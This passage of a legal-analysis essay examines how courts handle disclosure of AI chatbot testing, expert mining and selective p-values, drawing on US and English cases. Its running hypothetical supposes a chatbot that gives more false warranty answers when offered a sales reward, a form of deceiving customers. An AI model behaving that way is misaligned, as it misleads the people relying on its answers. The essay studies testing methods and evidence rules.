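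How a party plans to use its tests therefore explains the outcomes better than authorship does. The authors in *Tremblay* said they would prove their case with other evidence, and the studios could draw on subscribers' prompts, but the music publishers wanted a jury to accept what their own witnesses had found. A plaintiff who uses a few outputs to start a lawsuit can probably withhold the failed tests, at least for a while, but one who presents its testing at trial will probably have to disclose more. The dates of the publishers' tests matter mainly because the publishers had different uses for the earlier and later ones.

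A party can use counts of attempts and successes to test a claim that an output is easy to obtain, because 10 successes in 12 attempts and 10 in 12,000 support very different conclusions. The counts don't show whether the prompts resembled anything an ordinary person would write, so a party that wants to prove that needs other evidence.

Trial-level judges made all of these decisions, and other courts are free to disagree. Starbuck's case against Google, for example, is in a Delaware state court. If Starbuck or someone working for him typed the questions that produced Gemini's supposed admission of "engineered bias", and that person testifies about it, Google could use van Keulen's reasoning to ask for the rest of the questioning. Starbuck could reply that the conversation predates the lawsuit and that disclosing the number of attempts should be enough. That reply would be weak, because the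 dispute is about whether the questions led Gemini to its answer.

### Applying the rulings to an incentive-variation test

Suppose an investigator runs the warranty tests under the supervision of the buyer's lawyer and will testify that a reward doubled the rate of false answers. (The rules for expert witnesses are different.) The shop would have a strong argument for disclosure, because the buyer would be relying on its own testing for the central claim. Richlin's point about the subscribers' prompts would not help the buyer, because the shop's customer records contain no comparison between conversations with and without the reward.

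The shop would still have to ask for the right numbers. In the copyright cases, each output was a success or a failure on its own, depending on whether it contained the lyrics. In an incentive-variation test, the evidence is the difference between two groups, and truthful answers in the group without the reward help the buyer, so a simple count of false answers can mislead.

Suppose the filed set, one of the buyer's 24 sets of 400 conversations, has 24 false answers with the reward and 12 without it, while the other 23 sets together have 416 with the reward and 416 without it. If the court ordered only the kind of count that van Keulen required in October, the shop would learn that 868 of the 9,600 conversations contained a false answer. That is 9%, the same overall rate as in the filed set, so the undisclosed tests would seem to confirm the filed result. Separate counts for conversations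 with and without the reward would show that the reward made almost no difference, with 440 false answers with it and 428 without it.

Even with those totals, the shop would not know how many comparisons the buyer had to choose from. It would need the results of each set separately and the number of measures the investigator applied. The buyer could label the sets 1 to 24 to provide those results without revealing the wording of any prompt. If the numerator is the significant result that the buyer reported, the denominator has to be the number of comparisons the buyer tried, not the number of conversations. No court appears to have extended van Keulen's principle this way, but the extension follows from her reason for adopting it.

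The shop would have a weaker claim to the wording of the unreported tests. Van Keulen ordered full disclosure because the publishers' witnesses would say that anyone could have written their prompts. The buyer's investigator could avoid saying that and testify only that one particular instruction changed the chatbot's answers. The shop would then get the full wording of the filed test, and counts might be enough for the other tests. But if the investigator said that rewards in general make the chatbot lie, the shop would need to know whether praise, sales targets and bonuses had the same effect.

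The same reasoning should apply to developers, although the plaintiffs withheld the tests in all three cases. If an employee of the shop testified that 300 conversations had produced no lies, the buyer could fairly ask how many other conversations the shop had tested and how many lies they contained. The buyer might also have a stronger argument than the shop for obtaining fact work product. If the shop has withdrawn the version that misled the buyer, only the shop may be able to test it, so the buyer would have no practical way to get equivalent results.

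### The arguments for and against protection

Lawyers in federal court must make a reasonable inquiry before they sue. If they expected to have to hand over every failed prompt, some would test less, or test in ways that left no record. This could lead to weaker lawsuits, because failed tests sometimes persuade a lawyer that a client has no case. The failures can also help the opponent prepare, since they show what the plaintiff's lawyer looked for and where the search failed. Developers know their systems better than plaintiffs do and can usually afford to run their own tests.

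Richlin added that every court filing reflects a lawyer's choices about what to include, so a rule that selective disclosure waives the protection would leave almost nothing protected. This is a good answer to a demand for everything, but it is less convincing for statistics. Leaving out 71 tests changes how much the 72nd proves, whereas the strength of a legal argument does not depend on which weaker ones the lawyer omitted.

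Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Should Anthropic get discovery of Concord Music's investigatory prompts and outputs* (2025) argues for disclosure because a defendant must be able to check whether an investigator fabricated results or used methods that no normal user would try. The full set of attempts also shows how well the guardrails work, and effective guardrails are evidence that a company did not infringe willfully. The blog discloses that its author later took part in a brief supporting Anthropic, but the argument also applies to developers' tests. In a deception case, the equivalent evidence would be a company's efforts to stop its chatbot from misleading people, which bear on whether the company was reckless.

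The arguments for protection apply mainly to the content of the prompts. An opponent who learns that a party ran 24 comparisons learns nothing useful about the lawyer's theory of the case, and can't find that number by running its own tests. Disclosing counts broken down by comparison would therefore address most of the statistical objection while revealing little of the lawyer's strategy.

Van Keulen's December order leaves a way to hide a search. A lawyer could run all 24 sets personally and give the investigator only the winning prompt, since the order would cover the investigator's tests but not the lawyer's. If the investigator then ran 400 new conversations once and reported the result, that would be a confirmatory test, so the hidden search would do less damage. But the test would not show whether the effect depended on one odd wording, because the wordings that had failed would stay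 in the lawyer's files.

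## Experts who testify and experts who are never called

The buyer's lawyer would normally hire experts to run the tests. In federal court, an expert who will testify has to disclose nearly everything behind the opinion, while one who only advises the lawyer usually discloses nothing. A party that hires both kinds can hide a search through 72 specifications without breaking any rule.

### What Rule 26 makes experts disclose

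Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a party to name each expert it may call at trial. An expert hired to testify must also write a report that gives their opinions, the basis and reasons for them, and the facts or data they considered. The report is due at least 90 days before trial unless the court sets another date. The other side can also question the expert under oath at a deposition.

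The word "considered" covers more than the data that support the opinion. If the buyer's testifying expert ran all 72 specifications and looked at the results before choosing one, the expert should also disclose the other 71.

Since 2010, the rule has protected an expert's draft reports and most communications with the lawyers on the same side. The opponent can still ask about the expert's pay, any facts or data from the lawyers that the expert considered, and any assumptions from the lawyers that the expert relied on. According to the drafting committee's note, these provisions don't protect the expert's own testing or notes of it. The opponent can therefore ask about a failed test even if a draft report that mentions it stays private.

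Consulting experts have much stronger protection. An opponent ordinarily can't use written questions or a deposition to find out what they know or think. Gelbach (2014) explains in *Expert Mining and Required Disclosure* that the law protects them for the same reasons it protects lawyers' work product.

The main exception is for "exceptional circumstances", in which the opponent has no practical way to get facts or opinions on the same subject elsewhere. If the shop has withdrawn the version of its chatbot that misled the buyer, the buyer could use this exception to ask for the results of tests the shop's consultant ran. The shop would have a weaker case for getting the buyer's results, because it can test the chatbot itself whenever it likes. But it couldn't learn from its own tests how many specifications the buyer's consultant had tried.

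Courts disagree about whether expert shopping, which means consulting several experts and calling the most favourable one, is itself an exceptional circumstance. In 1990, a federal court in Louisiana held in *Coates v. AC & S* that it was. A federal court in Alabama rejected that view ten years later in *Pickett v. IBP*. It is also unclear whether a party has to reveal its consultants' names. The Supreme Court had settled neither question when Gelbach wrote.

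### A consultant searches and a witness testifies

Suppose the buyer's consultant tries all 72 specifications and tells the lawyer that a commission on each warranty gave the best result. The lawyer passes that specification to a testifying expert and doesn't mention the others. At the deposition, the shop's lawyer asks how many specifications the expert tried, and the expert truthfully says one.

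The harm depends on which conversations the testifying expert relies on. If the lawyer gives the expert the consultant's 400 conversations, the expert has to disclose them, but their p-value of 0.036 was still selected from 72. If the expert runs 400 new conversations, those serve as a confirmatory test and the new p-value is sound. But the expert might still tell the jury that "rewards" make the chatbot lie, without knowing that praise, bonuses and sales targets had made no difference.

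The shop can still ask whether the lawyer supplied the specification, because the rule allows questions about facts and assumptions that came from the lawyer. If the expert says yes, the shop can then ask why the test used a commission instead of a bonus. If the expert can't answer, the test depends on a choice that nobody can justify without relying on the data, which is the weakness the appeal court in *Karlo* suggested judges look for.

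### Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell

In May 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered a party to disclose its testifying expert's AI prompts, apparently the first such order in a federal court. The expert had used AI to sort documents and was not testing an AI system, so the decision applies to chatbot tests only by analogy.

The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell companies and others over a fuel terminal in New Haven. It says they have failed to prepare the terminal for floods and severe storms. The foundation hired Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science, as an expert witness. Her assistant, Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI models to find potentially relevant documents among those the defendants had produced, and Oreskes reviewed the results. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, she described the AI at her deposition as a "sieve".

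When the defendants asked for the prompts, the foundation objected on three grounds, and Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish rejected them all. Reason's *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are Subject to Compelled Discovery* quotes his order. The foundation argued that prompts were outside the scope of discovery, but Farrish held that an expert's methodology is open to discovery and that narrowing down the documents was part of that methodology. The foundation also cited an agreement between the parties not to seek each other's "expert notes, drafts, or communications". Farrish held that such an agreement must be "quite clear" to block relevant discovery, and that prompts were not clearly "notes".

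Finally, the foundation said it had nothing more to hand over, because Oreskes had used "search terms" instead of prompts and it had already disclosed those terms. But Kaurov's sworn statement had mentioned prompts, so Farrish ordered the foundation either to disclose them or to search diligently and formally confirm that it had no more. The defendants could seek sanctions if that confirmation turned out to be untrue.

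The difference between a search term and a prompt also matters in chatbot tests. Minerva26's *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026) explains that a search term is only one part of the instruction a model receives, and that people usually revise the instruction after seeing the output. Kaurov had worked this way and had not kept a complete log. In the warranty test, an expert who disclosed the question about water damage but not the system prompt or earlier wordings of the question would omit much of what determined the result.

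Prompts can also show what an expert set out to find. Koebler (2026), in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, reported on an expert who used ChatGPT to write a report defending 3M in a $61 million lawsuit over a fatal explosion. The title quotes one of the prompts.

District Judge Vernon Oliver suspended Farrish's order in June but upheld it in full on 20 November. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), he added that the prompts were part of "the basis" for Oreskes's opinions. This strengthens the ruling, because Rule 26 requires an expert's report to include the basis for the opinions even if the opponent never asks for it. The foundation has until 18 December to comply.

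The Initial Report's *When an Expert Team Used AI to Search Case Documents* (2026) notes that Farrish did not rule on lawyers' prompts, work product or whether Oreskes's testimony was admissible. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) says that earlier decisions do not clearly distinguish AI work that informs an expert's method from preliminary research that the expert discards. The results of the 71 unreported tests were the reason for choosing the 72nd, so "discarded research" would be a poor description of them, though the buyer could use it.

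Farrish's order covered prompts used by Oreskes "or her team". The same wording would cover an assistant who ran the buyer's 72 specifications for the testifying expert, but probably not a consultant who reported only to the lawyer.

The parties might also agree to keep such tests private. *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) recommends that discovery agreements expressly cover AI, since the Connecticut agreement failed partly because it did not. If the buyer and the shop had both searched for favourable results, both might prefer an agreement that clearly protected failed tests, and the judge might never learn about either search.

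### Expert mining

An expert who repeats a test until it gives the desired answer takes a risk, because the other side can ask about it at the deposition and then ask the judge to exclude the evidence. A lawyer can avoid that risk by hiring several experts, having each run the test once, and calling only the one with the most favorable result. Gelbach calls this "expert mining". The expert who is called can testify truthfully, and Gelbach thinks only a strained reading of the American Bar Association's model ethics rules would forbid the practice.

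In Gelbach's example, a defendant is liable if some soil is contaminated. The test wrongly finds contamination in clean soil 5% of the time and misses real contamination 25% of the time (75% power). The table shows each side's chance of getting at least one wrong result in its favour, combining Gelbach's figures with others calculated in the same way.

| Experts hired | Plaintiff, if the soil is clean | Defendant, if the soil is contaminated |
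|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25% |
| 3 | 14% | 58% |
| 5 | 23% | 76% |
| 10 | 40% | 94% |
| 15 | 54% | 99% |
| 50 | 92% | Over 99.9% |

The plaintiff would have to hire 20 experts on average to get one misleading result, and the defendant only four. A test with a 5% limit on false positives typically misses real effects much more often than that, so Gelbach concludes that mining is often cheaper for the side without the burden of proof, which is usually the defendant. This doesn't prove that defendants mine more in practice, because that also depends on which disputes reach trial.

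The difference is larger in the warranty case. The buyer would need 28 experts to have an even chance of getting a false positive in its favour. If the reward really raises the rate of false answers from 6% to 12%, and the shop hires only two experts, there is about a 69% chance that at least one of them will miss the effect.

In Gelbach's model, if enough money is at stake and neither side has to disclose the experts it doesn't call, each side keeps hiring experts until one gets a helpful result. The jury then hears one expert for each side whether or not the soil is contaminated, so it learns nothing from either. Few court decisions discuss expert mining, but this is weak evidence that it is rare, because the rules that protect consulting experts from disclosure also hide the mining.

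### Would disclosure stop it?

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, suggested in 1999 that lawyers who call an expert could be required to name every expert they had approached as a possible witness. Jurors who learned that an expert was one side's twentieth choice could reasonably infer that that side's case was weak.

In 2010 the law professor Christopher Robertson proposed that an intermediary choose the expert, perhaps at random from a list of qualified people, and that the expert give an opinion without knowing which side had asked for it. A party that disliked the opinion could keep it private and hire an ordinary expert. But a party that used a blinded expert at trial would have to disclose every other blinded opinion it had obtained on the same question. Robertson expected this to discourage parties from trying repeatedly for a favourable opinion, because it would not be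 very persuasive alongside an unfavourable one.

Gelbach replied that two conflicting results do not always cancel out. Suppose a soil test has a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 20%, and the jury starts out thinking that the soil is as likely to be clean as contaminated. The plaintiff then discloses one positive result and one negative one. If the soil is clean (the null hypothesis), the probability of a positive followed by a negative is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If it is contaminated, the probability is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The order makes no difference to the answer. By Bayes's rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis in the light of the evidence, the probability that the soil is clean is

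0.0475 / (0.0475 + 0.16) ≈ 0.23.

A positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one because this test produces false negatives four times as often as false positives. A plaintiff whose first expert found nothing might therefore hire a second, even knowing that the jury would hear about both. After the first expert's negative result, the probability that the soil is clean would be about 0.83, and a positive result from the second would lower it to 0.23. But if the first two experts found nothing and the third got a positive result, the probability that the soil is clean would be about 0.59, and the plaintiff would not have shown that contamination was more likely than not.

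Disclosure therefore reduces mining without ending it, but the jury can allow for what remains. To do this properly, the jury needs to know what the other experts found, but Posner's rule would give it only their names. Gelbach also considers requiring parties to disclose the reports of experts they don't call, with unrelated material removed.

### Excluding every expert after the first

Gelbach explains that courts could eliminate mining by requiring disclosure and excluding any expert a party hires after its first on the same question. A party would then have no reason to pay for a second opinion, because the jury could never hear it. If a party called no expert, the jury could infer that the party had hired one and received an unhelpful answer.

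Gelbach has several doubts about this policy. A party may have a good reason to replace an expert, such as a badly written report or poor speaking skills, so judges would have to hear explanations. The policy would also rely on parties to admit they had hired an earlier expert, although much of discovery already relies on honesty and courts could punish lawyers caught hiding one. A jury that knows about all the experts may decide more accurately if it hears more opinions. Exclusion would save money but discard information, and it could change which cases settle in ways that are hard to predict. Gelbach leaves open whether disclosure alone would be better.

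Disclosure alone seems preferable for chatbot tests. Another 400 conversations cost only $8, so discouraging extra tests saves little money. The results may also be more informative when combined, as they would be for the shop's three runs of the same experiment.

### Robertson's reply

In a response published later in 2014, *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution*, Robertson argued that lawyers seldom need to mine for experts, because each new one has to learn the case at hundreds of dollars an hour and a lawyer can often predict what an expert will conclude. He cites a study of doctors who frequently testified about birth injuries, in which only 21% split their work nearly evenly between plaintiffs and defendants. A lawyer who handpicks a sympathetic expert needs only one, so neither Posner's list nor a ban on later experts would expose the bias.

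Robertson also thought Gelbach's calculation would rarely apply, because few experts have known error rates. Nobody has measured how often a particular doctor wrongly concludes that a colleague was careless. Even a statistician's stated error rate may depend on choices made after seeing the results. And a party with an unfavourable blinded opinion would usually do better to hide it and hire an ordinary expert than to try another blinded one. Posner's rule leaves no such alternative, so Robertson considered it a better target for Gelbach's objection. Robertson and Gelbach agree that mining can't mislead a jury that sees every opinion and weighs them correctly.

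Chatbot tests resemble Gelbach's soil tests more than a doctor's judgement. The expert chooses the false-positive rate and can calculate the power for an effect of a given size, although both figures assume that the expert fixed the analysis in advance. But Robertson's point about cost remains important, because it makes a large team of experts unnecessary. One consultant can run all 72 specifications for $192, so rules that count experts would miss most of the search:

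| Proposal | What the shop would learn about the consultant's 72 tests |
|---|---|
| Posner's list of experts | The consultant's name at most, and only if the lawyer had approached the consultant as a possible witness |
| Gelbach's disclosure of uncalled experts' reports | All 72 results, provided that the consultant reported them |
| Gelbach's disclosure of the number of experts, with exclusion | That there was an earlier expert, which could keep the testifying expert out of court |
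| Robertson's blinded experts | Nothing, because the consultant was not blinded |

A disclosure rule for such tests would have to count comparisons, whoever ran them. (Courts can also appoint a neutral expert, but rarely do.)

Blinding could still help with the choice of specification. Under Robertson's plan, though, the party supplies the question and the information the expert should use, so the buyer's lawyer could ask a blinded expert to test the exact prompt the consultant had found. An intermediary could prevent this by accepting only a general question, such as whether sales incentives make the chatbot give more false answers about warranties. The blinded expert would then choose the prompts and the measure without knowing which result would please the client.

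### Leaving fewer choices to the expert

In *Statistical Learning Can Help the Judiciary Fulfill Its Gatekeeping Role*, Baker (2025), a law professor at Berkeley, recommends a different way to limit experts' discretion. Experts would rely less on models they specify themselves and more on algorithms that derive an estimate from the data. Baker's examples come from securities litigation and corporate valuation.

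In the warranty case, an algorithm could draw customers' questions at random from the shop's logs, run each with and without the reward, and estimate the average effect. The expert could then no longer pick the wording that worked best. But someone would still have to choose the algorithm, its settings, the version of the chatbot and the definition of a false answer. An expert could try several algorithms and report the most helpful one, and a consultant could try them first without the other side finding out. Baker's approach would protect the court only if the expert committed to one algorithm and its settings before the expert or the consultant had seen any results.

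## The English rule on experiments made for litigation

English patent courts regulate experiments made for a lawsuit, whoever runs them. A party that wants to rely on such an experiment must announce it before trial, and the opponent can ask to watch a repeat. The party may also have to disclose the "work-up", the preliminary tests that led to the experiment. If these rules applied to the warranty case, they might require the buyer to disclose some of its 71 unreported tests.

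### The notice of experiments

The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 63A* sets out the procedure for experiments in cases about patents and similar rights. A party that wants to rely on an experiment made for litigation must serve a notice of experiments, which states the facts it wants to prove and gives full particulars of the experiment. The opponent then has 21 days to say whether it admits each fact, and may ask to inspect a repeat of the experiment. If the opponent does not admit a fact, the first party needs the court's permission to rely on the experiment. Getty and Stability used such notices for AI prompts in their trade mark dispute.

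The Patents Court's guide (June 2026 edition) includes a specimen order that lets a party answer its opponent's experiments with its own. A party that breaks the order's directions on experiments can't use the evidence without permission. Under the guide, parties should also consider whether they need experiments at all, and they can apply for a streamlined procedure without them.

A witnessed repeat would be especially useful for a chatbot test. If the reward has no effect and the buyer's p-value of 0.036 came from a lucky search, a repeat with 400 new conversations has only a 2.5% chance of producing a significant result in the buyer's favour. For $8, the shop would get a confirmatory test even if it never learned about the search. But a repeat of that size could easily miss a real effect, so the parties would do better to agree on the larger test, with 353 conversations in each group.

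Nobody can repeat a test on a version that no longer exists. In *Shire Pharmaceutical Contracts Ltd & Anor v Mount Sinai School of Medicine*, Birss (2011) ordered a company that had kept a frozen sample of the enzyme from its experiment to hand it over, so that its opponent could understand the experiment and perhaps explain the results. By the same reasoning, if the shop relied on tests of an old version that it still had, a court could order it to give the buyer access to that version.

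### Mayne Pharma and the inevitable result

English law normally lets a party keep its litigation experiments private under legal professional privilege. In the 1990s, two patent judges disagreed about experiments that a party had run and then dropped. *Element Six Technologies Ltd v IIa Technologies Pte Ltd* (Yeo, 2018), a Singapore judgment that reviews the English cases, describes the dispute. Mr Justice Jacob thought it could hardly be right for a party to suppress experiments that undermined its case. Mr Justice Laddie replied that lawyers abandon experiments for many reasons, such as an unclear result or an expert who would make a dreadful witness. He compared this to interviewing several experts and keeping only some of them, which courts did not hold against a party.

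Mr Justice Pumfrey considered this question in *Mayne Pharma v Debiopharm* (2006). Mayne sought to revoke a patent on a method of preparing a cancer drug. It argued that anyone who followed the instructions in two earlier publications would inevitably use the patented method, and it served a notice of experiments to prove this. Debiopharm asked Mayne to disclose its work-up experiments.

Pumfrey ordered Mayne to disclose it. He thought Laddie's comparison was wrong because an expert's opinion is subjective, while courts use experiments as a fixed point for judging the experts. He held that a party waives privilege in the work-up when it serves the notice, since the court and the opponent must be able to check that they have all the relevant material. He doubted that the waiver went further, but did not decide the point.

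The rule suited Mayne's claim because failed attempts can directly contradict a claim that a result is inevitable. Wolters Kluwer's *The Edges of Mayne Pharma explored* describes a hypothetical team that tries to make a compound from a vague published recipe. The first dozen attempts fail, and the team then discovers that it must stir the mixture for three hours over steam, leave it open for a weekend and change the proportions. After that, it can make the compound every time. A notice that described only the final method would be accurate but would omit the evidence that an ordinary reader of the recipe would probably have failed.

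### Magnesium Elektron and SafeStand

In April 2017, in *Magnesium Elektron v Neo Chemicals*, Birss held that the rule also covers experiments used to prove something other than an inevitable result. Later that year, in the same case, the deputy judge Daniel Alexander considered how much a party has to disclose. The claimant had relied on experiments to show that the defendants' products infringed its patent, and had earlier tested other companies' products for comparison. The defendants wanted the records of those earlier tests.

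Alexander refused and, as Yeo explains, limited disclosure to the preliminary investigation leading to the particular experiment in evidence. Disclosure did not extend to the rest of an experimental programme, even if the experiment's design had drawn on earlier work. He thought the *Mayne Pharma* rule applied most clearly to inevitable-result cases and to cases about "completeness of data". In the latter, the question is whether an experiment gives the same result each time, so a party should not be able to show only the runs that went well. In other cases, he advised judges to be cautious about finding a waiver.

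Yeo followed this approach in a dispute over synthetic diamonds. He refused to order disclosure of all abandoned experiments after the plaintiff swore that it had not dropped any simply because it disliked the results. But he ordered the plaintiff to disclose how it had calibrated its equipment, because a calibration error could make a non-infringing diamond seem to infringe. The closest equivalent in a chatbot test would be records of how an expert checked an AI grader against human judgements.

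*SafeStand v Weston Homes* (2023) went further than *Magnesium Elektron*. SafeStand held patents on trestles that support builders' platforms. Weston argued that the frames in its own system were not trestles, and relied on experiments measuring how much sideways force each structure could withstand. According to Lambert (2023), in *Patents Court Practice*, Weston confirmed that these experiments had no work-up and no repeat runs, so a rule limited to those would have produced no disclosure. But a table in the laboratory's report listed 23 tests, with a column for frame height. SafeStand's expert expected Weston's shorter frames to be considerably more stable than the tall ones, and that difference could have defeated Weston's argument.

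The deputy judge, Campbell Forsyth, held that Weston had waived privilege in the report's other experiments on relative stability, including those with frames of a different height. Weston was using its results to support a general claim about how trestles differ from its frames, and the court could not tell whether the difference was consistent without seeing the other tests. SafeStand could have run its own experiments, but Forsyth thought this would be expensive and less effective than disclosure.

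### Merck v Halozyme

Mr Justice Mellor returned to the narrower approach in July 2026, in a dispute between Halozyme and Merck Sharp and Dohme (MSD). Halozyme says an enzyme in a cancer treatment sold by MSD infringes its patent on modified enzymes. To fall within the patent, a modified enzyme must be at least 120% as active as an unmodified one, and the patent lists 37 unmodified sequences that could be used for the comparison. Halozyme first said it would use sequence 35, which ends at the same point as MSD's enzyme, but it eventually served a notice based on sequence 3, which it had bought ready-made.

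*Merck Sharp & Dohme (UK) Limited v Halozyme, Inc* (Mellor, 2026) records that MSD asked for documents about any other comparator that Halozyme had made, tried to make or tested. MSD based its request on Halozyme's delays. In January, Halozyme's lawyers had asked for more time because they could not produce and analyse the comparators by the deadline. In February, they blamed a faulty reagent. MSD suggested that Halozyme had either failed to make other comparators and settled for the one it could buy, or tested several and preferred the results from that one.

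The second possible explanation was a search like the buyer's, but a witness for Halozyme stated that the company had never compared MSD's enzyme with any other comparator. That left the failed attempts to make a comparator, which MSD wanted to use to show that the patent did not explain the invention well enough for others to carry it out. Mellor would not infer this from the delays, because a problem with a reagent does not necessarily mean that the patent's explanation is inadequate. He added that MSD could run its own experiments to prove this.

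He also held that the notice set the limits of the waiver. Halozyme was trying to prove infringement with sequence 3 alone, and if it succeeded, a failed experiment with sequence 35 would not change the result. A waiver that covered every issue in the lawsuit would be far too wide. Halozyme had already disclosed five preliminary experiments and the parts of two others that used the same conditions as the experiment in the notice. Mellor let it withhold the rest of those two. He found the reasoning in *SafeStand* hard to follow and preferred *Magnesium Elektron* wherever the two conflicted.

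His point about sequence 35 makes sense if the experiment with sequence 3 is reliable on its own. It would not apply to a p-value that a party had picked from 72 tests. If one of those tests finds no effect from a manager's praise, that doesn't contradict the claim that a commission makes the chatbot lie, but it makes the commission result weaker evidence.

An earlier ruling in the same lawsuit limits what a party can gain by keeping its tests private. Halozyme had also sued over a second patent, but dropped that claim two days before its notice was due. It said it had honestly believed in the claim because of experiments done for a German case, but it did not disclose all of that work. Hacon (2026), in *Merck Sharp and Dohme (UK) Limited v Halozyme, Inc*, refused to draw any inference from Halozyme's assertion of privilege. But he held that Halozyme could not withhold the experiments and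 also ask the court to assume they supported its belief. Because nothing else supported that belief, he found the claim had been speculative, weak or thin, and ordered Halozyme to pay costs on a more generous basis than usual. Halozyme is appealing.

That reasoning could matter in a deception case, where a company may say it honestly believed its chatbot was truthful. If the company cited internal tests to support that belief but refused to disclose them, a court could disregard the tests.

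### Which of the 72 tests are work-up?

Suppose an English court applied the patent rule to the buyer's notice. The filed test used a commission on each warranty and the version of the chatbot the buyer had used, and it measured outright false statements as a share of all conversations. The table groups the other 71 specifications by how they differ from the filed test.

| Unreported tests | Specifications | Under *Magnesium Elektron* | Under *SafeStand* |
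|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversations, other two measures | 2 | Probably disclosed | Disclosed |
| Commission, other three versions | 9 | Probably separate | Disclosed if the notice makes a claim about the chatbot in general |
| Other five framings, same version | 15 | Probably separate | Disclosed if the notice makes a claim about rewards in general |
| Other framings, other versions | 45 | Probably separate | Disclosed if the notice makes both general claims |

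The answers under *Magnesium Elektron* depend on whether the expert ran new conversations after choosing a framing. If the expert tried all the framings, chose the commission because it worked best and then ran 400 new conversations, the earlier tests led to the filed experiment and look like work-up. If the expert instead filed one of the original 24 sets, the other 23 did not lead to it in the same way, and the buyer could call them separate experiments in a wider programme. The narrow rule is therefore more likely to expose the search in the first case, where the new conversations make the p-value sound, than in the second, where the p-value is misleading.

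Even the narrow rule might expose part of a search like this. Halozyme disclosed the parts of its other experiments that used the same conditions as the filed one. The tests of the other five framings include 1,000 conversations without a reward, run on the version the buyer used and under exactly the same conditions as the filed control group. If 90 of those contain a false answer, pooling all 1,000 with the filed group's 12 in 200 raises the control rate from 6% to 8.5%, and the p-value for the commission from 0.036 to about 0.11.

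The shop also has a good argument for getting the rest. Alexander held that the extent of a waiver depends partly on what a party implies when it puts a document forward. A party that reports p = 0.036 in its notice implies that chance would rarely produce such a result, which is untrue if its expert chose it from 72 results. A judge could accept this argument and still follow *Magnesium Elektron*, but none of these cases involved a p-value a party had selected this way. If the judge rejected the argument, the buyer's lawyers could keep the waiver narrow by claiming only that one instruction affected one version.

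In *Concord*, the American court ordered counts even for some tests whose prompts stayed private. The English rule gives the opponent the documents behind any test that qualifies as work-up, but none of the English judges ordered a count of the other tests. The Unified Patent Court, which serves a group of European Union countries, has a broader written rule. According to DLA Piper's *Experimental evidence in patent litigation*, a party that relies on an experiment must disclose any earlier attempts at similar ones. That rule would probably cover most of the 72.

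### What the rule costs

Wolters Kluwer describes a golden rule among English patent lawyers of avoiding experiments unless a case absolutely needs them. Experiments are very expensive, they can fail while the other side is watching, and the court often finds them irrelevant. The duty to disclose the work-up is another reason to avoid them. That duty discourages selective testing, but it may also discourage a party with a sound experiment.

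The procedure also takes time. The Patents Court aims to hold trials within 12 months of a claim where possible. In Birss's case, the company served its notice in October, expected to repeat the experiments in February and had a trial date in May. Extensions delayed Halozyme's notice by about two months, and deciding MSD's application for more disclosure took another seven weeks. In *SafeStand*, the ruling came almost six months after Weston first served its notice.

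A chatbot test would avoid most of the laboratory costs, because the buyer could repeat all 24 sets for $192 and put the 72 results in a short table. But lawyers' arguments about which tests count as work-up could easily cost more than the warranty claim is worth. Alexander preferred cheaper methods in less clear cases, and Wolters Kluwer's *Disclosure relating to experiments* names two: a formal request for further information and written questions to the other side's expert. The shop could use either to ask how many comparisons the expert had made. However, if the buyer claimed privilege over the answer, the court would still have to decide how far the waiver went.

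## What a court could require

English judges can order a party to disclose the preliminary work behind an experiment, and American judges have ordered counts of failed prompts. No court appears to have asked how many comparisons a party had to choose from. A judge who wanted that information from the buyer could demand total counts, counts for each comparison, the complete test log, or a new test.

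### Four demands

| Demand | What the shop would learn | Added cost | How the buyer could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total counts | The number of conversations and false answers | Almost none | Add easy questions |
| Counts by framing, model version and measure | All 72 results | A few hours of the expert's time | Omit or merge rows |
| Complete log with settings | The wording and order of every test, including abandoned ones | Review of 9,600 conversations, and probably a dispute over work product | Run tests from an account nobody knows about |
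| Confirmatory test | Whether the effect appears in new data | $14, plus grading | Run several and report one |

Either side can distort the totals by adding easy questions. Suppose the shop asks 300 questions about water damage and gets 30 false answers, a rate of 10%. If it adds 2,700 questions about opening hours, which the chatbot always answers correctly, it can report 30 false answers in 3,000 conversations, or 1%. The buyer can add easy questions to only one group. Suppose 24 of 200 answers are false in each group, with and without the reward, so the reward has made no difference. If the buyer adds 200 questions about opening hours to the no-reward group, that group's rate falls to 24 in 400, and the buyer can report that the reward doubled the rate from 6% to 12%.

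Counts for each framing, version and measure are harder to distort. The buyer would hand over 72 rows, each with the number of conversations and false answers with and without the reward. The shop could then correct for the number of comparisons and see whether the other framings gave similar results. Each row should also identify the questions by number or topic, because a party could otherwise mix easy ones into every row. A label such as "sales bonus" reveals a little about the lawyer's thinking, but the wording of the prompts stays private.

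The complete log is the only one of the four that would expose a garden of forking paths, since it shows which prompts the expert reworded and when. It should include the expert's analysis scripts as well as the transcripts. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) compared the code behind a large set of data analyses with the written reports on them. The reports alone revealed about 64% of the decisions in AI agents' code and about 53% of those in human researchers' code.

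A protective order limits who may see disclosed material, which makes handing over a log less risky. In Concord's case against Anthropic, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Anthropic label all its users' conversations "Confidential". The court rejected a blanket "attorneys' eyes only" label, but allowed that label for the most detailed usage figures and for training data that Anthropic had not made public. The buyer's log would need the "attorneys' eyes only" label until any confirmatory test was over, because engineers who had seen the prompts could adjust the chatbot to answer them well.

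A confirmatory test removes the advantage of having picked a lucky result, though it reveals nothing about the earlier search. The judge would treat the 72 earlier results as exploratory, so the expert could use them to explain the choice of test but couldn't present their p-values to the jury. The confirmatory test still wouldn't show whether the effect depends on one odd wording.

The second and fourth demands therefore work best together, because the counts show how widely the effect holds and the new test shows whether it was due to chance. The complete log is worth a dispute over work product only if a witness makes claims about the wording, as the music publishers' witnesses planned to, or if the shop has reason to doubt the counts.

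### Checking that the disclosure is complete

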